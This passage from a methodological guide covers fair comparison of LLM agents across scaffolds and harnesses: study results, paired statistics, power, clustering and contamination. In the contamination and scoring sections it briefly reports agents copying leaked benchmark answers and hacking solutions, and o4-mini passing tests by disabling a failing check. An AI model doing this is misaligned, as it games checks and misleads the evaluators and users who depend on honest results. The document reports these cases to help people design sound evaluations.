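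Planner-actor-rater and plan-then-execute had identical tools, so tool differences can't explain a gap between their scores. At Level 2, with failed runs counted as wrong, Haiku scored 20 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with plan-then-execute (95% interval 12 to 29), while Gemini scored 11 points lower (4 to 19). The other three models showed no clear difference. These opposite results are the study's best evidence that the right scaffold depends on the model. Haiku may have done better because it writes weaker plans and needs a rater to catch the resulting mistakes, but Starace didn't test that.

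Starace also switched reasoning off for every model to control costs. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help most when the model can't reason before it acts, so the advantage of the two planning scaffolds could shrink with reasoning on. The answers to the GAIA questions are public, and some of the high Level 1 scores may come from memorized answers.

The study did not test the models without a scaffold, so we can't tell how much any scaffold improved on a direct answer. The results do show that this gain would vary widely with the scaffold. Whatever Opus would have scored on its own, its gain at Level 2 would be 14 to 28 points larger with planner-actor-rater than with this version of ReAct.

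### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran a broader but less controlled comparison in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000 in total. Before this study, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

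On two of the benchmarks, each model ran both in a scaffold built for that benchmark and in a general-purpose one. Models scored higher in the specialised scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons on software repair and 9 of 12 on reproducing the results of research papers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang et al.) quotes leaderboard scores for software repair in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised scaffold and 34% in the general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

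On web browsing tasks, the better scaffold depended on the model. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, which controls a browser through an automation library, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Running the whole benchmark cost $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use and $171 with GPT-5 in SeeAct, and their scores were two points apart. Both the model and the scaffold differed between those runs, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

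Some apparent scaffold effects came from mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one customer service scaffold because its prompt contained examples from the test. On another benchmark, the task instructions called for a blank answer if the model couldn't find the information, while the scaffold's instructions were to answer anyway and set a flag to "false". Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the scorer counted the explanation as an answer.

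### Do scaffolds explain more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data, by then covering 18 models, to ask whether scaffolds or models account for more of the variation in scores. They started with a regression of the form

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = \beta \log c + \delta_b + \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is accuracy, $c$ is cost, $\delta_b$ is an effect for each benchmark and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The left side stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a point is harder to gain. Cost and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variance. The researchers then added an effect for each model, or instead an effect for each scaffold, and found that the scaffolds improved the explanation more.

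The comparison favours scaffolds because most appear on only one benchmark, so their estimated effects can fit that benchmark exactly. Each model appears on many benchmarks but gets a single effect, so a model that is strong at coding and weak at browsing is represented only by an average. Controlling for cost may also absorb some of the difference between models, since better models often cost more. The result is a sound description of price and performance in these runs, but it doesn't establish that scaffolds matter more than models in general.

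Gundlach and colleagues also report that, in the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched the general-purpose one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving would equal about two years of progress. They calculated the saving by comparing the best results at each price in each scaffold. Those results can come from different models, so part of the saving may come from using a cheaper model. A saving this large is also far from typical, since Kapoor and colleagues found the general-purpose scaffold cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

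A change of scaffold can also reorder a ranking. For GAIA, the rank correlation between two scaffolds (Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones) was 0.17. The chance that a random pair of models keeps its order is

$$\frac{1+\tau}{2} = \frac{1.17}{2} \approx 58\%,$$

not much better than a coin toss. On a benchmark of scientific programming, the order barely changed.

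### Commercial scaffolds and extra modules

A more elaborate scaffold is not reliably better than a plain ReAct loop. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 231 tasks using real online services, such as planning a route with Google Maps or analysing share prices from Yahoo Finance. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 29.4% of the tasks with a ReAct scaffold and 26.4% with the agent from Cursor, a coding software company. OpenAI's o3 completed 26.4% with ReAct and 31.6% with OpenAI's own agent kit.

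The first difference is seven tasks and the second is twelve, so chance could explain one or both. The first difference came from web search, where ReAct completed 12 of the 55 tasks and Cursor's agent completed 4, but Cursor's agent was one task ahead on everything else. Luo and colleagues suggest that Cursor's agent relied on its built-in search instead of the benchmark's search tools. Eight of the twelve tasks that OpenAI's kit gained were in financial analysis.

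In *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower in the company's own Claude Agent scaffold than in a ReAct scaffold. The benchmark has 15 office tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from a course website and emails, and varies how much material the agent must search without changing the task. In ReAct, the model succeeded 96.0% of the time with about 8,000 tokens of material and 14.7% with 256,000. With 128,000 tokens, it scored 34.0% in ReAct and 26.7% in Claude Agent. Each length had only 75 test cases, so the 7-point loss is uncertain, but the trajectories show how it could happen. The model launched many sub-agents to collect quizzes and assignments without giving them the tools to do so. It then had to start again with much of its context already full, and eventually made up some details.

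Zeng and colleagues also added features to the ReAct scaffold one at a time, with 128,000 tokens of material. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Added feature | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Summarising a long history | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Reporting how much context is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Files for keeping notes | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
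| Calling tools from a program | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

With the last feature, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, and only the program's final output enters the context. This raised every model's score by 9 to 13 points. Telling the model how much context remains and giving it files for notes helped Gemini and GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek did worse with both. A developer who tested these two features on only one model could draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

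In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a memory feature lowered an agent's accuracy on two of three types of data. Their benchmark, DDR-Bench, gives an agent a database of hospital records, wearable sensor data or company accounts without a question to answer, then checks its findings against a list of facts. The standard scaffold is a minimal ReAct loop that keeps the whole history in the context. Liu and colleagues replaced the older part of that history with a summary that the model could update, and tested this on one model, Qwen3-Next-80B. The accuracy of its final reports fell from 31.1% to 25.2% on company accounts and from 20.8% to 14.3% on hospital records, but rose from 32.9% to 35.9% on sensor data.

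Giving the same model a larger reasoning budget also had mixed effects. On company accounts, the extra reasoning partly replaced exploration, and the agent took 12 steps instead of 28. The score for its final report rose from 31.1% to 37.3%, but the score for the findings it wrote down along the way fell from 45.6% to 36.4%.

### Why a scaffold suits one model and not another

Gundlach and colleagues speculate that training is one explanation, because a company can train a model inside its own scaffold and then adjust the scaffold to fit the model. On the benchmark of reproducing research papers, Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, but the researchers say their data can't show that joint training was the cause. *LOCA-bench* may show the same effect. Anthropic's version of calling tools from a program raised Opus 4.5's score to 49.3%, while Zeng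 and colleagues' version raised it to 40.0%. Zeng and colleagues think Anthropic's version is closer to the scaffold used in Claude's training, but Anthropic hasn't published the details.

The poor result with Claude Agent suggests that a model and scaffold need more than the same maker to perform well together. A model may have learned to use sub-agents on code and still use them badly on a course website. Running several companies' models in each of those companies' scaffolds would test the training explanation. If joint training matters, each model should do better in its own company's scaffold than the general quality of the model and the scaffold would predict.

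Context management is another explanation, because models differ in how much text they can take in and how well they use it. A summary can preserve the start of the history for a model with a small context window, but it leaves out details that a model with a larger window could have read. Summaries can also change behaviour, as in DDR-Bench, where the Qwen model with the summary tended to read more data at each step and, on company accounts, stopped after fewer steps. When Luo and colleagues had a second model summarise every tool result, success improved on map tasks but not on browsing or financial ones.

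Models can also misuse tools they don't know. The Yahoo Finance service in *MCP-Universe* needs different start and end dates to return a share price, and models often entered the same date twice. Letting a model try out the tools before the task raised Claude Sonnet 4's success in financial analysis by 7.5 points, but lowered it in browser automation. Claude's success on map tasks also fell, from 22.2% to 11.1%, when the researchers added unneeded tools by connecting seven services with 94 tools for every task. This adds to the earlier evidence that the fit between tools and task matters more than the format of the loop.

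Even the format can hinder particular models, as it did GPT-4o in one version of ALFWorld. Luo and colleagues couldn't test the open model GPT-OSS-120B with their ReAct prompt because the model didn't follow the required text format, so they ran it in OpenAI's kit.

### The argument that scores need a disclosed harness

Zhang and colleagues conclude that scores on long tasks are not comparable across models of similar ability unless the harness is known. Among such models, they expect differences between harnesses to be at least as large as differences between models. Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that the model receives only the context the harness constructs, not the full state of the task. The model therefore gets information about an error only if the harness passes it on. They infer that recovery from errors is a property of the harness and that a better model doesn't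 improve it.

That inference goes too far. The harness determines whether an error message reaches the model, but in a ReAct-style loop the model still has to work out how to respond. Their practical conclusion requires only the weaker claim that the harness and the model both contribute.

The claim was tested with three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each problem. The minimal harness kept the full history and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness shortened the history, described the tools more briefly and retried failed calls. The full harness also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

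| Model | Minimal harness (%) | Improved harness (%) | Full harness (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models.

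The ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. They picked three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were almost equal (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), and they designed the harnesses to differ in quality. The ratio could easily reverse with a small model in the set, or with three mature harnesses. Zhang and colleagues claim only that harnesses can matter more than models, and the experiment shows that.

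Average differences between harnesses account for 16.7 squared points of the table's variance, average differences between models for 0.6, and the interaction between harness and model for 1.8. Most of the harness effect was an improvement that all three models shared. The interaction was much smaller, but it contributed three times as much variance as the average differences between models, which is why the models' ranking kept changing. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons. Three of these depend on a lead of half a point, which is equivalent to one run of one problem.

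The trajectories suggest why the better harnesses helped. With the minimal harness, an agent often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The improved harness reduced malformed outputs and repeated searches. The full harness caught failed edits and tests that hadn't run, though neither harness gave the model more knowledge about the code.

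### Evidence that scaffold effects can be small

Other studies found that the choice of scaffold mattered less. Ríos-García and colleagues attributed only 1.5% of the explained variation to the choice between two scaffolds, and Vats and Golev found that three coding harnesses solved nearly the same share of tasks despite using very different numbers of tokens. Starace cites two further examples. Gringras studied 62,808 runs with six leading models and found that scaffolds had little effect on safety scores once the answer format was the same. Ndzomga compared 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold made agents' scores hard to predict but largely preserved their ranking.

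These findings are less contradictory than they look. Scaffolds that share their tools and their loop, like the two that Ríos-García and colleagues compared, leave little room for a difference. The largest effects came from comparisons in which one scaffold lacked useful tools, didn't recover from failures, or had been built for a different task. Rankings depend on the models as well. In the earlier notation, the difference between models $m$ and $m'$ in harness $h$ is

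$$(\alpha_m - \alpha_{m'}) + (\gamma_{mh} - \gamma_{m'h}).$$

When one model is much better than the other, the first bracket outweighs the second, so changing the harness doesn't change their order. The second bracket can decide the order when the models are close, as they usually are for a buyer choosing between two leading models.

Better models may not remove the problem either. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers have redesigned their harnesses as models improved, rather than discarding them. They also cite a case in which Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and success rose from 80% to 100%. A component that helped an earlier model can hinder a newer one, so a measured scaffold effect may become outdated even if scaffolds still matter.

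### Locking, crossing or taking the best

One response is to test every model in the same harness. This design needs the fewest runs and removes the average effect of the harness, but the interaction between harness and model remains, so a harness that happens to suit Claude will favour Claude. The ranking is valid only for that harness, which is enough for a company that will deploy it.

Another option is to test each of several models with each of several harnesses, as Starace and Zhang and colleagues did. The smallest such test has two of each. Only this design can show whether an agent's advantage comes from the model, the harness or the pairing, but it multiplies the cost of testing. The result still depends on which harnesses the tester includes. For example, an average over one good harness and two poor ones describes a mixture that nobody would deploy.

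Using a model's best score across several harnesses to estimate its maximum capability tends to give too high an estimate, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If three harnesses were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 5 points, about right for 100 tasks, the best score would average 4 points above the true one. With ten harnesses, the excess would be nearly 8 points. Running every harness on the same tasks reduces the excess by making the errors similar. Choosing the harness on one set of tasks and scoring it on another removes the excess.

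Unequal tuning effort can distort this design too. Starace notes that when the evaluator METR studied how long a task AI agents can complete, it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and much less on the rest. The same imbalance can arise between an agent and the same model without a scaffold.

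## How to run and report a fair comparison

Unequal tuning enters a comparison before the first run, as most other flaws do, and no later analysis can remove it. The order of work therefore matters:

1. State the question, and choose the comparison conditions that answer it, using the ladder described earlier. The tester should also write down the main comparison, the smallest gain that would matter and the planned analysis before collecting any data.
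2. Fix the model version and settings. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model behind an unchanged name, and that resellers may run the same model at different numerical precision. Alternating the conditions, instead of finishing one before starting the next, makes an unannounced change affect both.
3. Tune both sides with equal effort on separate questions, and record the hours spent and the prompts tried.
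4. Run every condition on the same tasks, several times if the budget allows, and start each attempt from a clean state.
5. Remove anything from the answers that would reveal the condition, and score them in random order.
6. Compare the conditions question by question.
7. Report the cost of every run, including the failed ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to make repeated answers agree, because this can change the score as well as the noise. In one of Miller's examples, the expected score rises from 67% to 75% only because the model now always gives its more probable answer.

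A null test checks the whole procedure and takes little extra work. The tester runs the bare model twice and analyses the two runs as if they were different conditions. If the analysis shows gains much more often than expected by chance, the analysis is flawed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test.

Official guidance is recent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a draft of general practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March 2026. NIST also published a guide to the statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026).

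### Analysing the results in pairs

Suppose that a tester puts 200 questions to a bare model and to an agent built on it. The bare model gets 100 right. The agent repairs 34 of the bare model's failures and spoils 16 of its successes:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bare model right | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Bare model wrong | 34 | 66 | 100 |
| Total | 118 | 82 | 200 |

With $b$ repaired and $c$ spoiled answers among $n$ questions, the gain is $(b-c)/n = 18/200$, or 9 points. Its standard error is

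$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 - 0.0081}{200}} \approx 0.035.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, from about 2 to 16 points.

An unpaired analysis uses only the two totals, 50% and 59%. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{200} + \frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{200}} \approx 0.050,$$

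which gives an interval from about −1 to 19 points, and this includes zero. The unpaired interval is wider because it allows for the possibility that one side happened to get easier questions, which can't happen when both sides answer the same ones. Miller calls the improvement from pairing a "free" reduction in variance. In this example it halves the variance, as doubling the number of questions would.

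McNemar's test asks whether the split between repaired and spoiled answers is more uneven than chance would produce. It ignores the 150 questions on which the two sides agree:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{18^2}{50} = 6.48, \qquad p \approx 0.01.$$

If the agent were as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. An exact calculation, which is more reliable when few answers change, gives 1.5%.

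The interval estimates the gain on a larger population of questions, assuming these 200 are a random sample of it. NIST distinguishes this "generalized" accuracy from accuracy on the benchmark itself, and notes that the two need different estimates of uncertainty. A hospital usually wants generalized accuracy because it needs to know how the system will perform on next year's patients. But if its 200 test cases all came from one ward, the interval does not account for differences between that ward and others.

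### How many questions a test needs

The *power* of a test is the chance that it will detect a gain of a given size. If the two sides disagree on a share $D$ of the questions and the true gain is $\delta$, Miller's formula for a paired test with one attempt per question becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(D - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a gain of 5 points and disagreement on a quarter of the questions,

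$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 - 0.0025)}{0.0025} \approx 780.$$

The test needs about 310 questions if the disagreement rate is 10%, and about 1,250 if it is 40%. The tester can estimate the rate with a small pilot, but should leave the pilot questions out of the final test.

With only 200 questions, the test would detect a true gain of 5 points about 30% of the time. A measured gain would have to be about 7 points or more to be significant, so every significant result in the expected direction would overstate the true gain. Small tests that are published because they found a significant gain therefore probably overstate it.

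Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The formula is sound, but the example contains an arithmetic error. Miller used a variance of 1/9 for the differences, but the example's assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number of questions needed to about 730.

Either number requires a lot of experts' time. Each question in *Legal Research Bench* took about four hours of attorneys' time, according to Drozdov and colleagues, so 780 questions would take over 3,000 hours. A firm that has only 200 questions should report the interval and not treat a non-significant gain as proof that the agent is no better. Two systems can be called practically equal only if the whole interval falls within limits set in advance, such as −3 to 3 points.

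### Repeated attempts and related questions

Running each question several times reduces the noise from the model's random choices, but not the noise from the choice of questions. If $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true gain between questions and $\sigma^2$ is the combined random variance of the two sides' answers, then $K$ attempts per question on each side give

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma^2/K}{n}}.$$

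Suppose that, of the 0.24 variance in the 200-question example, 0.10 comes from differences between questions and 0.14 from randomness in the answers. Three attempts per question would narrow the margin from ±6.8 points to ±5.3, and even unlimited attempts would narrow it only to ±4.4. An analyst who treated the 600 pairs of attempts as independent would report ±3.9, which is below that limit and therefore too narrow.

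That ±3.9 would be correct for 600 different questions. A tester with plenty of questions therefore learns more about the average gain by adding new ones than by repeating old ones. Repeats help when questions are scarce, and they also show whether the agent gives the same answer from one day to the next.

A *clustered bootstrap* produces a valid interval from repeated attempts:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
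2. For each question drawn, take all of its attempts under both conditions.
3. Calculate the gain, and repeat the process several thousand times.
4. Use the middle 95% of these gains as the interval.

Starace used 5,000 draws for the GAIA comparison and applied each draw to all three scaffolds at once, which kept the comparison paired.

If several questions concern the same contract, patient or company, the tester should draw those questions together as a group. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage was three times the one that ignored the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites work by Messing in which typical evaluation software produced standard errors that were 40–60% too small.

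### Whether the uplift differs between models

It is a common mistake to conclude that the agent helps only one of two models because the gain is significant for that model and not for the other. If the gains are 9 and 4 points, each with an independent standard error of 3.5 points, the difference between them is 5 points with a standard error of about 5. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 15, so we can't tell from the data which model benefits more.

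The right test looks at the difference between the gains. For two models, the tester can subtract one model's gain from the other's on each question and bootstrap the result. For more models, Starace used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which in simplified form is

$$\log\frac{p_{imh}}{1-p_{imh}} = u_i + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}.$$

Here $p_{imh}$ is the probability that model $m$ in scaffold $h$ answers question $i$ correctly, $u_i$ represents how easy the question is, and the other terms mean the same as in the earlier formula for average scores. A likelihood-ratio test then checks whether the data support including the interaction $\gamma_{mh}$.

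The regression measures gains in log-odds, which can lead to a different conclusion from percentage points. A rise from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds of success by 1.44, and a rise from 90% to 93% multiplies them by 1.48. These gains are almost equal in log-odds, but the first is three times the second in percentage points. A buyer cares about percentage points, so a report should give both measures.

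### Correcting for many comparisons

If an agent made no difference to any of 13 models, and a tester ran an independent test on each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 49%. Holm's method controls this risk. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the 9-point gain had the smallest p-value of six comparisons, its threshold would be 0.0083, and its p-value of 0.011 would no longer be significant.

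The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, which suits a broad search for tasks to study further. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, including any the user might prefer not to report. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids much of the problem, because that comparison needs no correction.

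### Crashes and missing answers

A run that crashes or ends without an answer should count as a failure in the main result, because it is a failure for the user. The tester should report the completed runs separately. Suppose 10 of the agent's 82 failures were crashes, six of them on questions the bare model got right. Without those 10 questions, the gain rises from 18 in 200 (9 points) to 24 in 190 (12.6 points).

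The larger figure estimates what the agent might achieve if its developer fixed the crashes, but it may be too high, as in the GAIA study, because the remaining questions are easier. Starace therefore also reported scores on a shared set of questions that every scaffold and model had completed at least once. Missing answers from the bare model, such as GPT-4.1's uncommitted diagnoses in the OpenManus study, need the same treatment.

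Retries need a rule that applies equally to both sides. Starace's software repeated runs that stopped because of a technical error, but never runs that ended in a wrong answer. Without such a rule, a tester who investigates only the agent's failures will give the agent extra chances.

Agents sometimes fail because the test itself is broken. Kapoor and colleagues found an obstacle such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed runs on three benchmarks. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer's command line. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking. A broken browser doesn't affect a bare model that never opens one, so defects like these can make an agent's uplift look too small.

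### Answers that the agent finds online

Leaked answers can inflate the agent's measured gain. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, an agent that can search may copy an answer, while a bare model can't. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, documented this with three search agents from Perplexity. On about 3% of the 2,500 very hard academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one and submitted that instead.

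When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions in their three benchmarks fell by about 15%. These were about 3% of all questions, so the copies on that site raised the overall score by half a point at most. Other sites can also hold answers. Limiting the search to pages from before the benchmark's release lowered scores further, possibly because it removed leaked answers on other sites or useful new pages.

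Exposure can be far more common in medicine, where websites reproduce old exam questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, it scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it. It found the answer online for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) and got about 95% of those right.

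These figures allow a rough estimate of how much leaks contributed to the 15-point gain. If the agent would otherwise have been right on 72.5% of the leaked questions, as it was overall without search, they added

$$0.24 \times (95 - 72.5) \approx 5.4 \text{ points}.$$

With search, the model scored about 85% on the questions unaffected by leaks. If it would have scored the same on the affected questions without the leaks, then the leaks added about 2.5 points. Most of the gain from searching therefore seems to be real.

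Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions where no suspicious page appeared in the search results, a gap that matches the reported figure. But the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, so copied answers can account for at most 2 points. A better test is to rerun the same questions with the source blocked, as Han and colleagues did.

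An agent may also see an answer that it didn't need. Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

Agents with general-purpose tools can find answers too. CAISI reviewed its own test records in 2025 and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved hacking challenges by finding solutions online. In one, it downloaded a published walkthrough and searched it for the format of the secret code it had to submit. OpenAI's o3 fixed two software problems after reading a newer version of the code that already contained the fixes. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents located a benchmark's official answers on Hugging Face or in a paper.

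The simplest remedy is to run the agent a second time with search disabled, but that also removes the legitimate benefit of searching. Other options are:

- Block the sites that host the benchmark. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline and allows only approved sites in its hacking tests.
- Give every system the same fixed collection of documents. This works only if the answers aren't in the collection. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the answers to the 100 exam questions. On a test made from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.
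- State the rules in the prompt. CAISI had not told models that they couldn't look up solutions to its hacking challenges.
- Save every query and page, and check them for the text of the question. CAISI uses several language models to flag suspicious runs and gives them the intended solution, which made them more reliable. People then check the flagged runs.
- Decide beforehand what happens to a run that breaks the rules. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* gives a score of zero to a solution found on the internet and requires the trajectory of every successful run.

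### Public test questions

A model's training data may also have contained the answers, and blocking the web does not fix that. Memorized answers can raise both scores, but they tend to make the uplift look too small because the bare model's score then leaves little room for improvement. Gemini's 97% without search may partly reflect memorization, though a strong model could also reach that score through medical knowledge.

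New, unpublished questions solve both problems. Drozdov and colleagues had attorneys write 413 legal questions around invented facts and released only 5 of them. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A firm can build a similar test from its own recent cases if the outcomes aren't public and the provider doesn't train on the test prompts.

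### Scorers that reward length or citations

An agent's answers are often longer than a single call's and contain more links, and a scorer may reward these features for their own sake. Suppose that both systems are right half of the time, and that the scorer accepts 90% of right answers from each. If it accepts 10% of the bare model's wrong answers but 20% of the agent's, because they look better researched, the measured scores are

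$$0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 10 = 50\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 20 = 55\%.$$

The agent appears to gain 5 points without being right any more often. If the scorer had the same error rates in both conditions, it would understate a real gain, but it wouldn't show a gain where there was none. A scorer's overall agreement with experts is therefore not enough. Experts should check a blind sample from each condition, and the report should give the scorer's error rates for each one.

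In *Legal Research Bench*, longer answers were more likely to be fully correct. This may be legitimate, since a longer answer has room for more of the required points. A tester can check by giving both systems the same word limit. Citations need a separate score, as the legal comparison showed. Removing the references before scoring the conclusion keeps them from influencing that score.

Bad work can also pass automated tests. CAISI found that o4-mini passed the tests on 5 of 498 software tasks without fixing the problem, for example by disabling the check that was failing. Using tests that the model can't see helps catch this.

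### Step and time limits

A developer who tries limits of 10, 20 and 40 steps on the test questions and reports the best result has tuned the agent on the test. The limit, like the prompts, should be chosen using the tuning questions. Reporting the score at several limits also helps, because a low limit can make an agent look less able than it is. *Benchmarks as Software* found that moving OpenAI models from one coding scaffold to another lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but that the gap closed when each task had a larger budget, because the weaker scaffold had been running out of time.

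Drozdov and colleagues checked that their three-hour limit per question didn't distort the results. Every fully correct answer took less than two hours, and 95% of all runs finished within about 50 minutes.

### Averages that hide harm

In the 200-question example, the agent spoiled 16 answers, and the average gives no hint of where. Suppose that the test has 120 research questions and 80 questions that need only general knowledge:

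| Type of question | Repaired | Spoiled | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Research (120) | 31 | 4 | +22.5 |
| General knowledge (80) | 3 | 12 | −11.3 |
| All (200) | 34 | 16 | +9.0 |

A firm with these results should send research questions to the agent and the rest to the bare model. The tester should define the question types before seeing the results, since almost any set of answers contains some group on which the agent did badly by chance. If the tester notices a pattern only afterwards, they should confirm it on new questions.

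An average score also doesn't show how serious each error was. Kapoor and colleagues point out that declining a task and leaking a customer's credit card details both score zero. Some of their agents booked flights with the wrong card. A bare model can't do that, so a report on an agent that can act should count harmful actions separately from wrong answers.

### What to report

Every report should include the four counts from the paired table, the interval for the gain, the number of attempts, the failed runs and the tuning effort on each side. It should also give the cost in money, the date of the prices, and the number of input, cached and output tokens, because prices change. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release. Response times should be measured in normal use, because running many tests in parallel can trigger a provider's rate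 limits and slow the responses.

A report should also describe the agent. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings: the execution environment and its budgets, tools, context management, rules for looping and retrying, logging, checks on the work, and permissions. The card would let readers see whether two scores came from comparable agents.

The conclusion that a gain supports depends on the comparison:

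| Agent compared with | Also disclose | What a reliable gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no tools | Reasoning setting; proof that the provider's tools were off | The whole system beats the model alone, for reasons still unknown |
| Vote or longer reasoning on an equal budget | Tokens used by each side; how the final answer was chosen | Extra computation, used in that way, doesn't explain the gain |
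| One-pass retrieval | Document collection; search method; passages found | The agent adds something to a single search |
| Full-context single call | Documents supplied; who selected them; prompt length | The agent beats one reading of the right documents |
| Fixed pipeline with the same model, tools and budget | Pipeline code; its author's expertise; hours of tuning | Choosing steps in the light of results helps on these tasks |
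| Same agent with search off | Blocked sites; leaked answers found | Search helps, once leaks are excluded |
| Same model in another scaffold | A Harness Card for each | One scaffold suits this model better on these tasks |
| Same pair of conditions on several models | Test of whether the gains differ | How far the uplift carries over to other models |
| The buyer's current method | Full cost; failures; harmful actions; mix of tasks | Switching would improve results on similar work |
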